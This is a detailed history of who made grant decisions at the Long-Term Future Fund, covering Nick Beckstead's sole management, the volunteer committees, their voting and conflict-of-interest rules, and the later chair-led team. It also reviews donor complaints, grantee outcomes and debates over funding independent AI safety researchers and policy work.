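# Who decided grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026

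## Nick Beckstead as sole manager, 2017–2018

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who believe that improving the prospects of people in the far future is among the most important things anyone can do today. Longtermist donors have mostly funded work to reduce existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and they have come to consider advanced AI the most important of these risks. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collected money for such work from early 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026.

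The LTFF was one of four funds on a donation platform called EA Funds. Donors chose a cause (global health, animal welfare, the long-term future, or the effective altruism community itself), and their gifts were pooled. A fund manager, usually someone with another job, then picked the recipients. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that built the platform, held the money, checked the manager's recommendations and paid the grants. Nick Beckstead was the LTFF's only manager until the autumn of 2018, and he chose its grants alone. Later the fund had several managers at a time, including a chair who assigned applications and led the team, as well as advisors who gave opinions but were not managers.

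### Why CEA chose him, and what donors expected

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in *Introducing the EA Funds* that Beckstead would manage two of the four funds, the LTFF and the one for the effective altruism community. Elie Hassenfeld and Lewis Bollard would manage the other two. All three men worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or for Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. CEA picked them for that reason, because it trusted the judgement of those two organisations more than anyone else's. It also thought that even if a manager found nothing special to do with a donation, the money would add to Open Philanthropy's spending in the same field, which CEA considered a great outcome. And because the managers knew what Open Philanthropy intended to fund, they could fill the gaps it left.

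Beckstead, a philosopher by training, was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, where he handled grants on global catastrophic risks. He had already done similar work for the EA Giving Group, a pool of private donors who let him choose where their money went. One philanthropist who read the proposal credited him with catalysing the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge. But another reader asked to see his track record, and thought the case for giving him full discretion rested on shared values and a good opinion of his judgement. A third said that he would now control most of the serious money for effective altruist organisations, so a body like CEA, where he was also a trustee, would have every incentive to convince him and little reason to convince anyone else. CEA's staff answered that they would publicise his trusteeship and hoped to recruit a wider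 range of managers later.

EA Funds opened on 28 February 2017. Vaughan (2017) had announced a three-month trial in *EA Funds beta launch*, but by April EA Funds had decided to continue beyond the trial (EA Funds, 2017).

CEA told donors on the LTFF's web page that their money would support organisations working on humanity's long-term prospects, especially by reducing risks from advanced AI. It also listed some reasons not to give. It warned people who preferred established organisations that the manager "has a track record of funding newer organizations", and said this trend was likely to continue as long as he found good opportunities. It warned people who doubted that the field needed more money that Open Philanthropy might fund many of the same things. Both cautions proved relevant, although the prediction about newer organisations was wrong.

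### The five grants

The fund made its first grant three weeks after its launch. Andrew Critch had just founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that gives existential-risk researchers administrative and technical help that universities are slow to provide, and he asked Beckstead for $50,000. Beckstead gave him $14,838, which was all the fund had. The EA Giving Group and a personal charitable account covered the rest. Beckstead explained in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) that the idea made sense to him, that he knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and that a year or two would be enough to see whether the grant had helped. He had not looked hard for other funders, because he saw himself as the natural first person to ask.

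Nearly seventeen months passed before the next payout, on 15 August 2018. Beckstead then emptied the fund in one go.

| Recipient | What it did | Amount | Share of all Beckstead's LTFF grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (March 2017) | Support for researchers on existential risk | $14,838 | 1.6% |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Technical research on keeping advanced AI safe | $488,994 | 52.5% |
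| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on reasoning and decision-making | $174,021 | 18.7% |
| CEA | Building the effective altruism community | $162,537 | 17.4% |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $91,450 | 9.8% |

The four grants of 2018 total $917,002, so established organisations received 98.4% of everything Beckstead paid out from the LTFF. That share is arguably 81%, because CEA was to spend its grant on a new project to expand academic research into global priorities, which could be counted as something new rather than as an established organisation.

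Beckstead (2018) explained his reasons in *July 2018*, a page that also covered $526,000 from the community fund. He suggested that the recipients use the money to free up their employees' time, for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics, though they could raise salaries or spend it on something else if they thought that wiser. He wrote that their work was much less short of funding than it used to be, and that this kind of spending would better reflect the value of staff time. He set the amounts roughly by headcount but favoured MIRI. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation.

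Beckstead excluded universities because he thought their rules made it hard to spend money on saving staff time. A philosopher of science objected that universities can use grants to relieve researchers of teaching, which saves them a lot of time. Beckstead was supported by the head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, who said Oxford could not pay for an employee's childcare or raise a salary above the standard scale to cover it. Both were right about their own examples. The exclusion followed from Beckstead's decision to use the money to save staff time, which was the odder choice. He had close to a million dollars for protecting humanity's future and proposed to spend it on making life easier for staff at four organisations that, by his own account, were not short of funds. MIRI (2018) announced its grant alongside a $1.02 million donation from an anonymous cryptocurrency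 investor.

Beckstead's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also drew comment. Its *CEA update, July 2018* (2018) disclosed that he was both a CEA trustee and the official who had investigated its latest grant from Open Philanthropy. A month later he made CEA a grant from the LTFF as well. Nobody produced evidence of bad faith, and CEA had disclosed the trusteeship from the beginning. But disclosure was the only safeguard, since no second manager had to approve his grants.

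### The complaints

By then, donors had been complaining for months. Stanley (2018), in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, reported in January that the LTFF held $348,167. A commenter calculated that this was 95% of all the money the fund had ever received, which is consistent with its having made one small grant. CEA told Stanley that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to pay out large sums at once, and it confirmed that the balance was held in cash. In April, Stanley wrote again to ask for payouts about every three months, low-risk investments for money that was waiting, and honesty about how much time the managers had.

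Evan Gaensbauer, who followed the funds without giving to them at the time, made the longest complaint in late July. He gave two conflicting figures for the LTFF's balance in April 2018, over $1 million and $348,167. The smaller figure had already appeared in Stanley's January post, so it was about two months old when Stanley repeated it in April. The larger figure fits the balances that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published in March, which were too high. CEA later explained in *EA Funds* (2018) that the March balances included money donors had promised but not yet paid, and that some of the biggest "donations" came from people trying out the website. The $917,002 that emptied the fund in August is the safest guide to its actual balance. By then the fund had grown to more than two and a half times its January size, helped by a rush of cryptocurrency gifts.

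Gaensbauer also wrote that most of the money might sit unspent for almost two years, misreading Beckstead's vague mention of 2019. Beckstead had promised in an April update to spend everything by 1 July 2018, and 2019 referred to the round after that. He missed the July deadline by some weeks.

Gaensbauer's main criticism still holds after these corrections. CEA had led donors to expect a manager who would look for new organisations, but Beckstead rarely did. Gaensbauer asked people to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until somebody published a better plan. One monthly donor to the LTFF replied that they were cancelling their donation.

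### Beckstead's reply

Beckstead replied in the discussion under Gaensbauer's post that he had focused on Open Philanthropy because the sums there were larger and he could make most of the grants he wanted to make through it. In April he had explained that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects because he had no time to vet them properly. He worried less about wasting money than about doing harm, since a weak project might represent important ideas badly, or continue after failing and keep a better one from taking its place.

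This explains the idle balance convincingly, but it also strengthens the complaint. If Beckstead had few uses for the money that Open Philanthropy would not cover, donors had little reason to give it through him and no reason to let it wait. The August grants did not require a delay, since he knew all four recipient organisations well. The lost interest was trivial. At the 1.7% Stanley quoted for short-term US government debt, $348,167 would have earned about $3,200 between the end of January and the payout. The delay itself may have cost more. Effective altruist organisations surveyed in late 2017 valued money a year away at 12% less than money in hand. At that rate, the wait would have cost about $22,000, though Stanley found 12% surprisingly high.

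Stanley had asked for quarterly payouts. Beckstead told people that he expected to make grants about once a year and had no plans to change that. Donors could now take the schedule into account when deciding whether to give.

The dispute about newer organisations is more evenly balanced. Beckstead pointed out that the main description of the fund did not mention them, that the disputed sentence was a warning to cautious donors, and that his early grant to BERI showed the warning was justified. He conceded that "likely" was too strong and should have been "may". At the launch he had not known how the money would be divided. Since then he had met fewer new groups he wanted to back than he expected, and CEA had opened EA Grants, a separate programme for small projects. This clears him of deceiving anyone, as Gaensbauer said, but it does not explain why the sentence was still on the page in July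 2018, three months after Beckstead had publicly said he would mostly support organisations he had funded before. Gaensbauer fairly blamed CEA for that.

EA Grants was closed to applications and had not said when it would reopen. Sending small projects there made sense as a division of labour, but people with new ideas and no connections were shut out of the LTFF and mostly shut out of the suggested alternative. BERI had just put out a call for proposals, which helped a little.

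Bollard's record suggests that someone who worked at Open Philanthropy could do the job. He was also a program officer there, and by the end of June 2018 he had made 48 grants from the Animal Welfare Fund, many of them for $50,000 or less. One commenter guessed that the two managers differed because Bollard often wanted to fund things that Open Philanthropy would not, while Beckstead could usually persuade it to fund what he wanted. That mostly fits Beckstead's own account, but he also said that he had wanted to make his Open Philanthropy grants bigger and had not been able to, and that this was a large part of the reason for the August list. So the LTFF gave organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported extra money that it would not provide, though donors may not have needed an intermediary for that.

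Some donors were content with Beckstead as manager. A former CEA employee who gave to both funds wanted someone like him, who spent his working life on these questions among well-informed colleagues. But these donors were relying on his attention, and he had little to spare.

### The handover to a team

Beckstead agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could find a qualified one, and said in July that this was under consideration. According to CEA, he had already told the charity around the time of his April update that he was interested in stepping down, and the search for successors had begun in late May. Gaensbauer's post therefore did not cause his departure, but no one had told Gaensbauer or the other critics about these plans, and they might have been less angry if they had known.

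When CEA announced the change in August, it said it had moved staff off EA Funds to other projects early in 2018 and regretted saying so little about it. It also admitted that it had expected managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy to easily find grants that their employers would hesitate to make but that were as good as the employers' own. This had not always happened. CEA worried that drawing every manager from those two organizations narrowed the range of opinion behind funding decisions. It told donors who were deeply involved in the community that they might do better to choose for themselves where to give.

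In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* introduced a committee of five managers for the LTFF and a fixed schedule of three grant rounds a year. CEA said that donor feedback had inspired much of the change. Beckstead stayed on as an advisor. He later ran the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, and by February 2025 he was leading the Secure AI Project, an AI policy organisation he had founded.

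## The volunteer committee chaired by Matt Fallshaw and Matt Wage, 2018–2021

Five volunteers with other work took over from Beckstead in October 2018. Matt Fallshaw, the chair, had co-founded the wallet company Bellroy and spent nearly half his time on projects for MIRI, the institute that had received more than half of Beckstead's grant money. Oliver Habryka ran LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Helen Toner worked on AI policy and was at Georgetown University by the following spring. Matt Wage was earning to give, which means taking well-paid work in order to donate much of the income. Alex Zhu had co-founded a software company. Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation, another effective altruist charity, served as advisors.

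The Centre for Effective Altruism expected five people to put in more hours than one person would, explain their grants more fully and know more potential applicants. It also wanted more people to gain experience of grantmaking. It worried most that a team might fail to agree, so it let each fund work out its own voting procedure. Elie Hassenfeld continued to run the global development fund alone, partly so that the fund could serve as a control group.

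Fallshaw had picked his colleagues, in consultation with a CEA employee, for their intelligence, knowledge and connections. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dunja, a critic of how effective altruists funded research, asked what qualified the team to judge research grants. Fallshaw replied that they would consult outside experts whenever they didn't know enough. Dunja argued that specialists would have to judge the methods of every research project, since nobody would back a vaccine project just because they liked its aim and trusted the team. She wanted the managers to choose reviewers, as journal editors do, instead of trying to referee everything themselves.

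The managers were unpaid and had little time to look for reviewers. In *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?*, Habryka and colleagues (2018) took questions from donors that December. Habryka expected to spend three or four hours a week on the fund, rising to about 15 at busy times, and thought the others would spend less. One questioner calculated that if each manager worked 150 hours a year, at a value of $300 an hour, their time would cost $225,000, perhaps a quarter of what they gave away.

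Habryka also told donors that he would judge applications by his own understanding of the world rather than score them against a checklist. He would recommend a project if he believed that the problem mattered and the plan would work. He admitted that this made it harder for applicants to guess what he would like.

### How the managers voted

The committee rushed its first round to finish before the year-end giving season. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), it received more than 50 applications from small projects and awarded $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 available. MIRI got $40,000 and Ought, a non-profit that tries to apply ideas from AI safety research, got $10,000. The rest went to a summer school, a forecasting website and a one-day meeting of AI researchers. Several other applications looked promising, but the managers had no time to assess them.

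Habryka described the next round's procedure in the comments on the fund's April 2019 recommendations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The managers listed every application in a spreadsheet. Each manager, and any advisor who wished to, scored each application from −5 to +5, abstaining if they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls to discuss every application that at least one of them liked, contacted referees, interviewed some applicants and revised their scores. Nearly every successful application ended up with two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3.

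Some managers disliked the result, and Habryka agreed that the method favoured projects everyone found vaguely good over ones that anybody was excited about. So halfway through they tried another method. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, and those grants went ahead largely at that manager's discretion unless a colleague vetoed them. Each also proposed how to spend 45% of the budget, and the team added up these proposals until the money ran out. Each method chose only one grant that the other didn't, and the managers used the second.

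By late 2020 the managers were comparing applications by average score, and the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) announced a public document on how it chose grants. The managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak, about 40% of the total. The fullest description of the later steps comes from a different fund, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose team had earlier made grants through the LTFF. According to the ARM Fund's undated *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers may then read the assessment and add their own scores. The ARM Fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3", and specialists then check for legal problems.

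The same application can succeed or fail depending on the rule. Suppose someone asks for $30,000 to study AI safety for a year. The manager who investigates gives the application +4, three colleagues give it +3, 0 and −1, and the fifth manager abstains because the applicant is his sister. The total is 6 and the average is 1.5. In April 2019 this application would probably have succeeded under the first method, since it had two strong supporters and a total well above 3. Under the second method, the manager who investigated could have funded it from her own 15%, provided nobody vetoed it. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund would reject it.

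After the managers voted, CEA checked that each grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could pay the recipient. Habryka guessed that this work cost about $2,000 a grant, and said this was why the fund had a $10,000 minimum. Commenters replied that the minimum encouraged people with cheap ideas to ask for too much. The managers had evidently dropped it by November 2020, when they awarded one researcher $3,579.

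### The April 2019 round

The managers had already collected a month's applications for this round when someone unexpectedly gave the fund about $715,000. They reopened applications for two weeks, received almost 100 in all, and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. They recommended $250,000 of this for CFAR, MIRI and Ought. The other 73% was for individuals and small projects, which had received 1.6% under Beckstead. The managers had expected a smaller change. In December Habryka had predicted an even split, and a colleague had thought larger organisations would get 50–70%.

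Some managers explained their grants in much more detail than others. Toner justified her one grant, $17,900 for a workshop on careers in AI governance, in two sentences. Wage was nearly as brief about his four, and for two of them he cited unnamed people the fund trusted. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and gave almost the same reason every time, that the research was promising and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Zhu disclosed that one of the three had been chief technology officer of the company Zhu co-founded. He said that MIRI researchers would assess all three men's work. Donors could find out what the men planned to study but learned little about why Zhu expected the research to succeed.

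Habryka wrote up 14 grants, by his own count, and often gave reasons against his own recommendations. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student looking for ways to limit an AI system's side effects, although he doubted that this line of research would solve the central problems. He admired Turner for teaching himself the mathematics and publishing his ideas early, and he relied on other researchers who rated the work more highly. He was least sure about a $10,000 grant for someone to study AI safety before starting a doctorate, and said that with slightly more time he would have talked to the applicant.

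One reader found the report more informative than a typical one from GiveWell. Others feared that the harsher comments would discourage managers from writing so openly again. The write-ups were short by November 2019, but Habryka, in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups*, attributed this to restructuring and discussions about the fund's scope.

Habryka also disclosed how much grant decisions depended on whom the managers knew. He often rejected a good plan because he had no time to find out whether a stranger could carry it out. He had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he wrote about, but most applicants at least shared an acquaintance with someone on the team. He estimated that vetting a stranger properly took five to ten hours, and that doing this for every serious applicant would have taken two people a month of full-time work.

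A commenter answered that two people working for a month was reasonable for giving away nearly a million dollars. Another suggested spending 5% of the fund on staff, which would have been about $46,000 that round. The commenters had the stronger argument. Habryka himself thought that hiring a part-time assistant was plausibly right, though he did not know who would manage the assistant.

### A novel for mathematicians

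The recommendation that caused the most trouble was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 medallists at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the book, a fan novel of about 2,000 pages in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist.

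Habryka noted that many of the people he most respected in the community, including some of the fund's managers and grantees, had joined after reading the book. He also thought it taught scientific reasoning unusually well because readers could solve its puzzles themselves. He considered medallists the right readers because they were very clever and young enough to change their plans. The weakest part of his case, he said, was whether the team could do the job, since he did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. But Yagudin was working with people who had run similar projects, and Habryka saw little that could go badly wrong.

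A commenter called Morgan replied that none of this met the standard of evidence that effective altruists claimed for themselves. If the aim was to interest medallists in effective altruism, Morgan argued, books on the subject cost less than $43 a set, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, medallists were the teenagers who needed it least. Morgan thought that a newcomer who read about the grant would lose faith in the movement. Others worried about publicity, asked why the fund for community-building was not paying, or said that four thick volumes would put off people who might have read a booklet.

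Habryka answered that he did not want to recruit schoolchildren into a movement and thought it would be wrong to try. The organisers had read the novel and were happy to award it as a prize, but they would not have awarded a book about effective altruism. Yagudin added that $43 was an upper limit and that he had not promised the organisers anything.

Those replies address the cheaper books but not the lack of evidence. Habryka had noticed readers who later joined his community, but by his own account hundreds of thousands of people had read the novel, and he didn't estimate how many of them it had changed. His choice of recipients was easier to defend. Another commenter cited research by Agarwal and Gaule, who found that Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times likelier to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, than people with doctorates from the ten leading American departments.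 $43 was a low price for having any effect on people like that.

One critic said that such a grant should either not happen or happen in private. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains that a donor paid for the books privately before CEA had decided whether to approve the grant. CEA rejected another grant, $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout among effective altruists, because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round. CEA rejected that too, as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for it. Without these two grants, the April 2019 round came to $875,150 for 21 recipients.

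### New managers and conflicts of interest

Fallshaw left in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) announced. In the August round, the managers awarded $415,697 to 13 recipients, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). Zhu left early in 2020.

Wage then looked for people who knew more about AI, which partly met Dunja's objection. He appointed Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, a non-profit that studies how AI might develop. Each worked on one round as a trial before joining permanently, Gleave in March and Bergal in July. Vollmer moved from advising the fund to running all of EA Funds, and by December Nicole Ross of CEA was an advisor.

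The managers belonged to a small community and often knew the people who applied. In 2020 Habryka published a draft policy on such ties, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*. CEA already had rules about managers with direct financial or professional ties to an applicant, so the draft mostly covered personal ones. It required managers to recuse themselves from the vote if the applicant was close family or had been a romantic or sexual partner within the past year.

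Managers could vote despite other ties but had to disclose them. If the grant went ahead, the fund would publicly disclose an older romance of more than about three dates, a shared home, or a manager's close friendship with someone who worked for the applicant. Managers also had to disclose close friendships, which the draft defined as spending roughly four hours a month together, and joint projects that had taken more than 50 hours or involved at least $10,000. They did not have to disclose ordinary friendships. Under these rules, Zhu could have voted for his former colleague in April 2019, since he had disclosed the connection.

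Several readers thought this much too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and current collaborators, and to disclose all personal friendships. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and that they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole team could spare about an hour for each grant. If the manager who understood a project withdrew, the others would have to rely on that manager's judgment anyway or turn down a good project. He preferred to let the manager vote, disclose the tie and collect more outside references. He noted that Open Philanthropy was also reluctant to use recusals.

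His critics answered that a recused manager could still pass on information, and that colleagues who had to investigate for themselves would be less inclined to favour insiders. They also rejected the comparison with Open Philanthropy, which mainly advised a few very rich people who could ask it anything, while the LTFF's donors knew only what the managers published. The critics were clearly right about the comparison. Habryka was probably right about how recusals would affect a team with an hour for each grant, but the fund could have made more time by hiring someone.

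In September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund reported grants of $75,000 each to CHAI and AI Impacts, which involved the managers' first recusals under the enlarged team. Gleave, who worked at CHAI, took no part in discussing or voting on its grant, and Bergal, who worked at AI Impacts, stayed out of that one. Habryka wrote up the CHAI grant, with some doubts about CHAI's future, and Gleave wrote up the one to AI Impacts. Both grants went through, so recusal did not always prevent a grant. But these were easy cases, because both organisations were well known and several managers could assess them. Habryka had been worried about applicants whom only one manager understood.

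In November the managers tried another safeguard when they awarded up to $40,000 to a doctoral student who did not want a public report. They asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher unconnected with the fund, to review the decision, and he thought the grant was clearly good enough.

### What donors thought, and how the grantees did

In a 2020 survey, EA Funds asked donors how likely they were to recommend the LTFF to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, which the managers considered fairly low. This score is a poor measure of satisfaction, since some donors who liked the fund gave low scores because their friends had no interest in the far future.

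The donors' comments were more useful. Some donors were surprised that so many grants concerned AI, though CEA had said in 2018 that it expected the team to favour such work. EA Funds had been suggesting a default split of each donation between its funds, so people could support the LTFF without much thought. It now required donors to choose for themselves. Other donors wanted more grants to established institutions, the opposite of what Beckstead's critics had asked for, and EA Funds considered opening a separate fund for them. Donors also asked about conflicts of interest, and EA Funds promised stricter rules on grants to managers' acquaintances.

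None of this showed whether the grants had worked. Habryka had said in 2019 that the managers had no time to follow up on grants and would mostly look at results when grantees applied again. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) was the first systematic attempt to find out, and covered the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money | Share of money |
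|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI safety. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere did not know whether any of those viewers had become researchers or donors. He judged that a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow had been as successful as expected, largely because the centre's organiser told him the money had kept it open until it could support itself.

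Sempere put the overall success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately took risks. The results in his table are slightly better, with 11 of the 23 grants, or 11 of the 17 he could judge, doing at least as well as expected. But he relied mostly on web searches, and when he followed up on a few grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found that some had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also didn't compare the grantees with applicants the managers had rejected, so his figures can't show whether the managers chose well. People who had already done similar work tended to succeed, which suggests that a track record was a better sign of success than a promising idea.

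Sempere had some ties to the fund. It had awarded him $41,337 in November 2020, partly to work with Ozzie Gooen. Gooen had suggested the project and had received grants in both rounds under review. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest.

By November 2020, when a round brought in three times as many applications as the one before, the volunteers could no longer keep up. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions that December, Habryka said the team could not properly evaluate an organisation that had grown to $1 million a year, and Gleave said that every extra manager made coordination harder. According to the fund's *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), the managers had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to be able to spend $3–8 million in 2021. By then Bergal had replaced Wage as chair, and Gleave and Habryka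 were the only other regular managers.

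## Asya Bergal as chair, with guest managers and open applications, 2021–2023

In March 2021 EA Funds, which by then ran separately from CEA, announced new teams for three of its funds. It confirmed Bergal as chair of the LTFF and kept Habryka and Gleave on the team, with Beckstead and Wage among the advisors. By the time of her first payout report, Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, as Beckstead had before her.

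In 2018, Fallshaw had picked his colleagues himself. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Vollmer and Deere, 2021) describes a more competitive process. Existing managers, trustees and advisors nominated candidates, who could nominate others, and 66 newcomers applied across the three funds. Candidates evaluated a grant and wrote down ideas for finding projects, and candidates for chair also wrote a strategy. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing who had written it. Vollmer, Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Claire Zabel then made two-year appointments, with the first round as a probation period. Managers could now claim $40 an hour.

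Nobody could apply without a nomination. Vollmer argued that EA Funds needed people whose record it could check, because managers controlled a lot of money and saw sensitive data. He also argued that managers who knew many people in their field did better. He added that candidates recommended by EA Funds' own contacts did much better on the anonymous tests than those recommended by other candidates or community members. This is some evidence for relying on contacts, but people outside those networks never took the tests.

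### The guest managers

Bergal's team also invited guest managers, who joined for one or more rounds under close supervision. EA Funds hoped they would bring different opinions and get practice, and that it could later hire the best of them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) names three for the spring round: Daniel Eth, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Ozzie Gooen, the former grantee, who built forecasting tools; and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at MIRI.

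Hubinger was soon promoted from guest to regular manager. In *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*, Vollmer (2021) listed him as newly appointed on 17 June. Luisa Rodriguez, who had studied nuclear war and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, was a guest manager in June and July (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*).

Rebecca Kagan became a permanent manager later, probably in 2022, since she wrote none of the 2021 reports. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds, and she left the LTFF when FTX's collapse made her board work too demanding. Gleave and Hubinger had also left by mid-2023.

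### What the managers liked to fund

The three payout reports for 2021 list 79 grants totaling about $4.7 million, and the managers signed their write-ups. Much of the money went to individuals who wanted to study or do research on AI safety, often without an employer. Everyone on the team thought such grants could work, but they disagreed about what a researcher had to show to get one.

Gleave wrote that he set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research, because few people are productive alone. He recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who was moving into AI safety from theoretical computer science, because Shimi had a doctorate, talked to Hubinger for about an hour a week, and wanted a job at an organisation but couldn't find one during the pandemic. In July Gleave recommended $35,000 for Joe Collman, whom the fund had already supported twice. He liked Collman's ideas but would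 normally have expected more finished work after several years, and he warned that he would look harder for it next time.

Hubinger thought that researchers who had proved themselves deserved "a sort of tenure". He recommended $35,000 for John Wentworth, who wanted to test whether AI systems naturally learn the same concepts that people use. Hubinger found the project exciting, but wrote that he would have supported Wentworth anyway, to work on whatever Wentworth thought best. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

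The two men would probably have agreed about most applicants, because Gleave was mainly worried about people without much of a track record and Hubinger was talking about people who had one. They would have disagreed about someone with a good record but little recent output. Eth took a position between theirs when he recommended a third grant, of $80,401, for Tegan McCaslin's research on forecasting AI. He thought her questions were important and neglected, but he wrote several paragraphs about how people who work alone lose touch with their field, get little feedback and find few readers.

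A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum took Gleave's remark to mean that the fund was sceptical of independent researchers, who had done better than organisations in Sempere's review. Habryka replied that hardly any other funder had supported so many independent researchers, but he thought working alone was a trap for some people, who would waste their talent and be miserable.

Tenure also extended to the people a trusted researcher chose to work with. Hubinger had mixed feelings about a $3,273 project by David Reber, but recommended it because Reber would work with Michael Cohen, whose research Hubinger respected. Reber soon stopped working with Cohen, so the fund gave James Bernardi $28,320 for the same project, and Hubinger left the choice of collaborator to Cohen. Later that year Habryka recommended $45,000 for an apprentice of Wentworth's, though he had little information about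 the apprentice. These grants were reasonable if Cohen and Wentworth were good judges of people, which is a different skill from doing research.

Gleave estimated the value of grants in dollars more often than the others. A doctoral student at Oxford received $41,869 to spend on things like a cleaner and home office equipment. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would buy such a student two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior researcher's time but would lean against paying $200. He was more wary of paying for whole doctorates, because good students can usually get money elsewhere and the fund tends to hear from those other funders have turned down. He recommended $250,000 for Amon Elders because Elders was ineligible for most other funding in Britain after Brexit, and Elders then received five offers.

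Bergal often backed people who were respected outside effective altruism. She recommended $71,500 for Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, to improve an online course on the economics of advanced AI. Korinek hoped 50 students would finish it in the autumn. Bergal thought that was probably too few to find even one who would become really excited about the subject, but the course would run again. She also recommended $200,000 towards a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters would estimate existential risks. She expected outsiders to take the results more seriously because one of the organisers was Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting.

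### Other risks and public policy

EA Funds acknowledged in March 2021 that the LTFF's managers knew mostly about AI and broad questions of long-term strategy, and it planned to ask outsiders about everything else. One reader thought at least one manager should spend half their time or more on another long-term problem, such as pandemics or nuclear war, and was pleased that Gooen and perhaps Eth would qualify. Vollmer agreed. But Gooen, Eth and Rodriguez were all guests, and only Hubinger, another AI researcher, went from guest to permanent manager.

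Eth had no background in biology when he recommended $37,500 for BugSeq, a company that analyses genetic material to detect germs, so he asked an expert whether the general approach was useful. Bergal recommended $250,000 for a Belgian applicant to take a biology degree at the University of California San Diego. The applicant had a good reference from a biosecurity researcher, but Bergal relied partly on a website that ranked the university tenth in the world for biology. She worried that such grants would attract people who only pretended to care about existential risk. A specialist might have made the same decisions but could have given donors better reasons for them.

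In August 2022, *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (weeatquince, 2022) argued that the fund also neglected public policy. weeatquince knew of five applications from people who seemed competent, including three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and the managers had rejected them all. The only policy advocacy grant in the payout reports was a 2019 grant to weeatquince's own project, a group in the British parliament concerned with future generations. Some applicants had heard that their plans were risky but not what the risks were, or that an unnamed person had vetoed them. weeatquince thought that funders worried too much about what a project might do wrong and too little about what would be lost without it, such as the chance for reform that COVID-19 had created.

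Bergal replied that the fund regularly paid for policy research. In July 2021, for example, it had given $177,000 to help the Centre for the Governance of AI leave Oxford and become an independent non-profit. But she confirmed that she set a much higher bar for projects that worked directly with policymakers, and could think of only three such grants in the past year. These projects might promote harmful policies or turn a shared concern into a partisan one. They might also give officials a bad impression of everyone who worried about the long-term future, or discourage better people from approaching the same officials. She relied heavily on advisors who worked in policy, though she noticed that they disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good.

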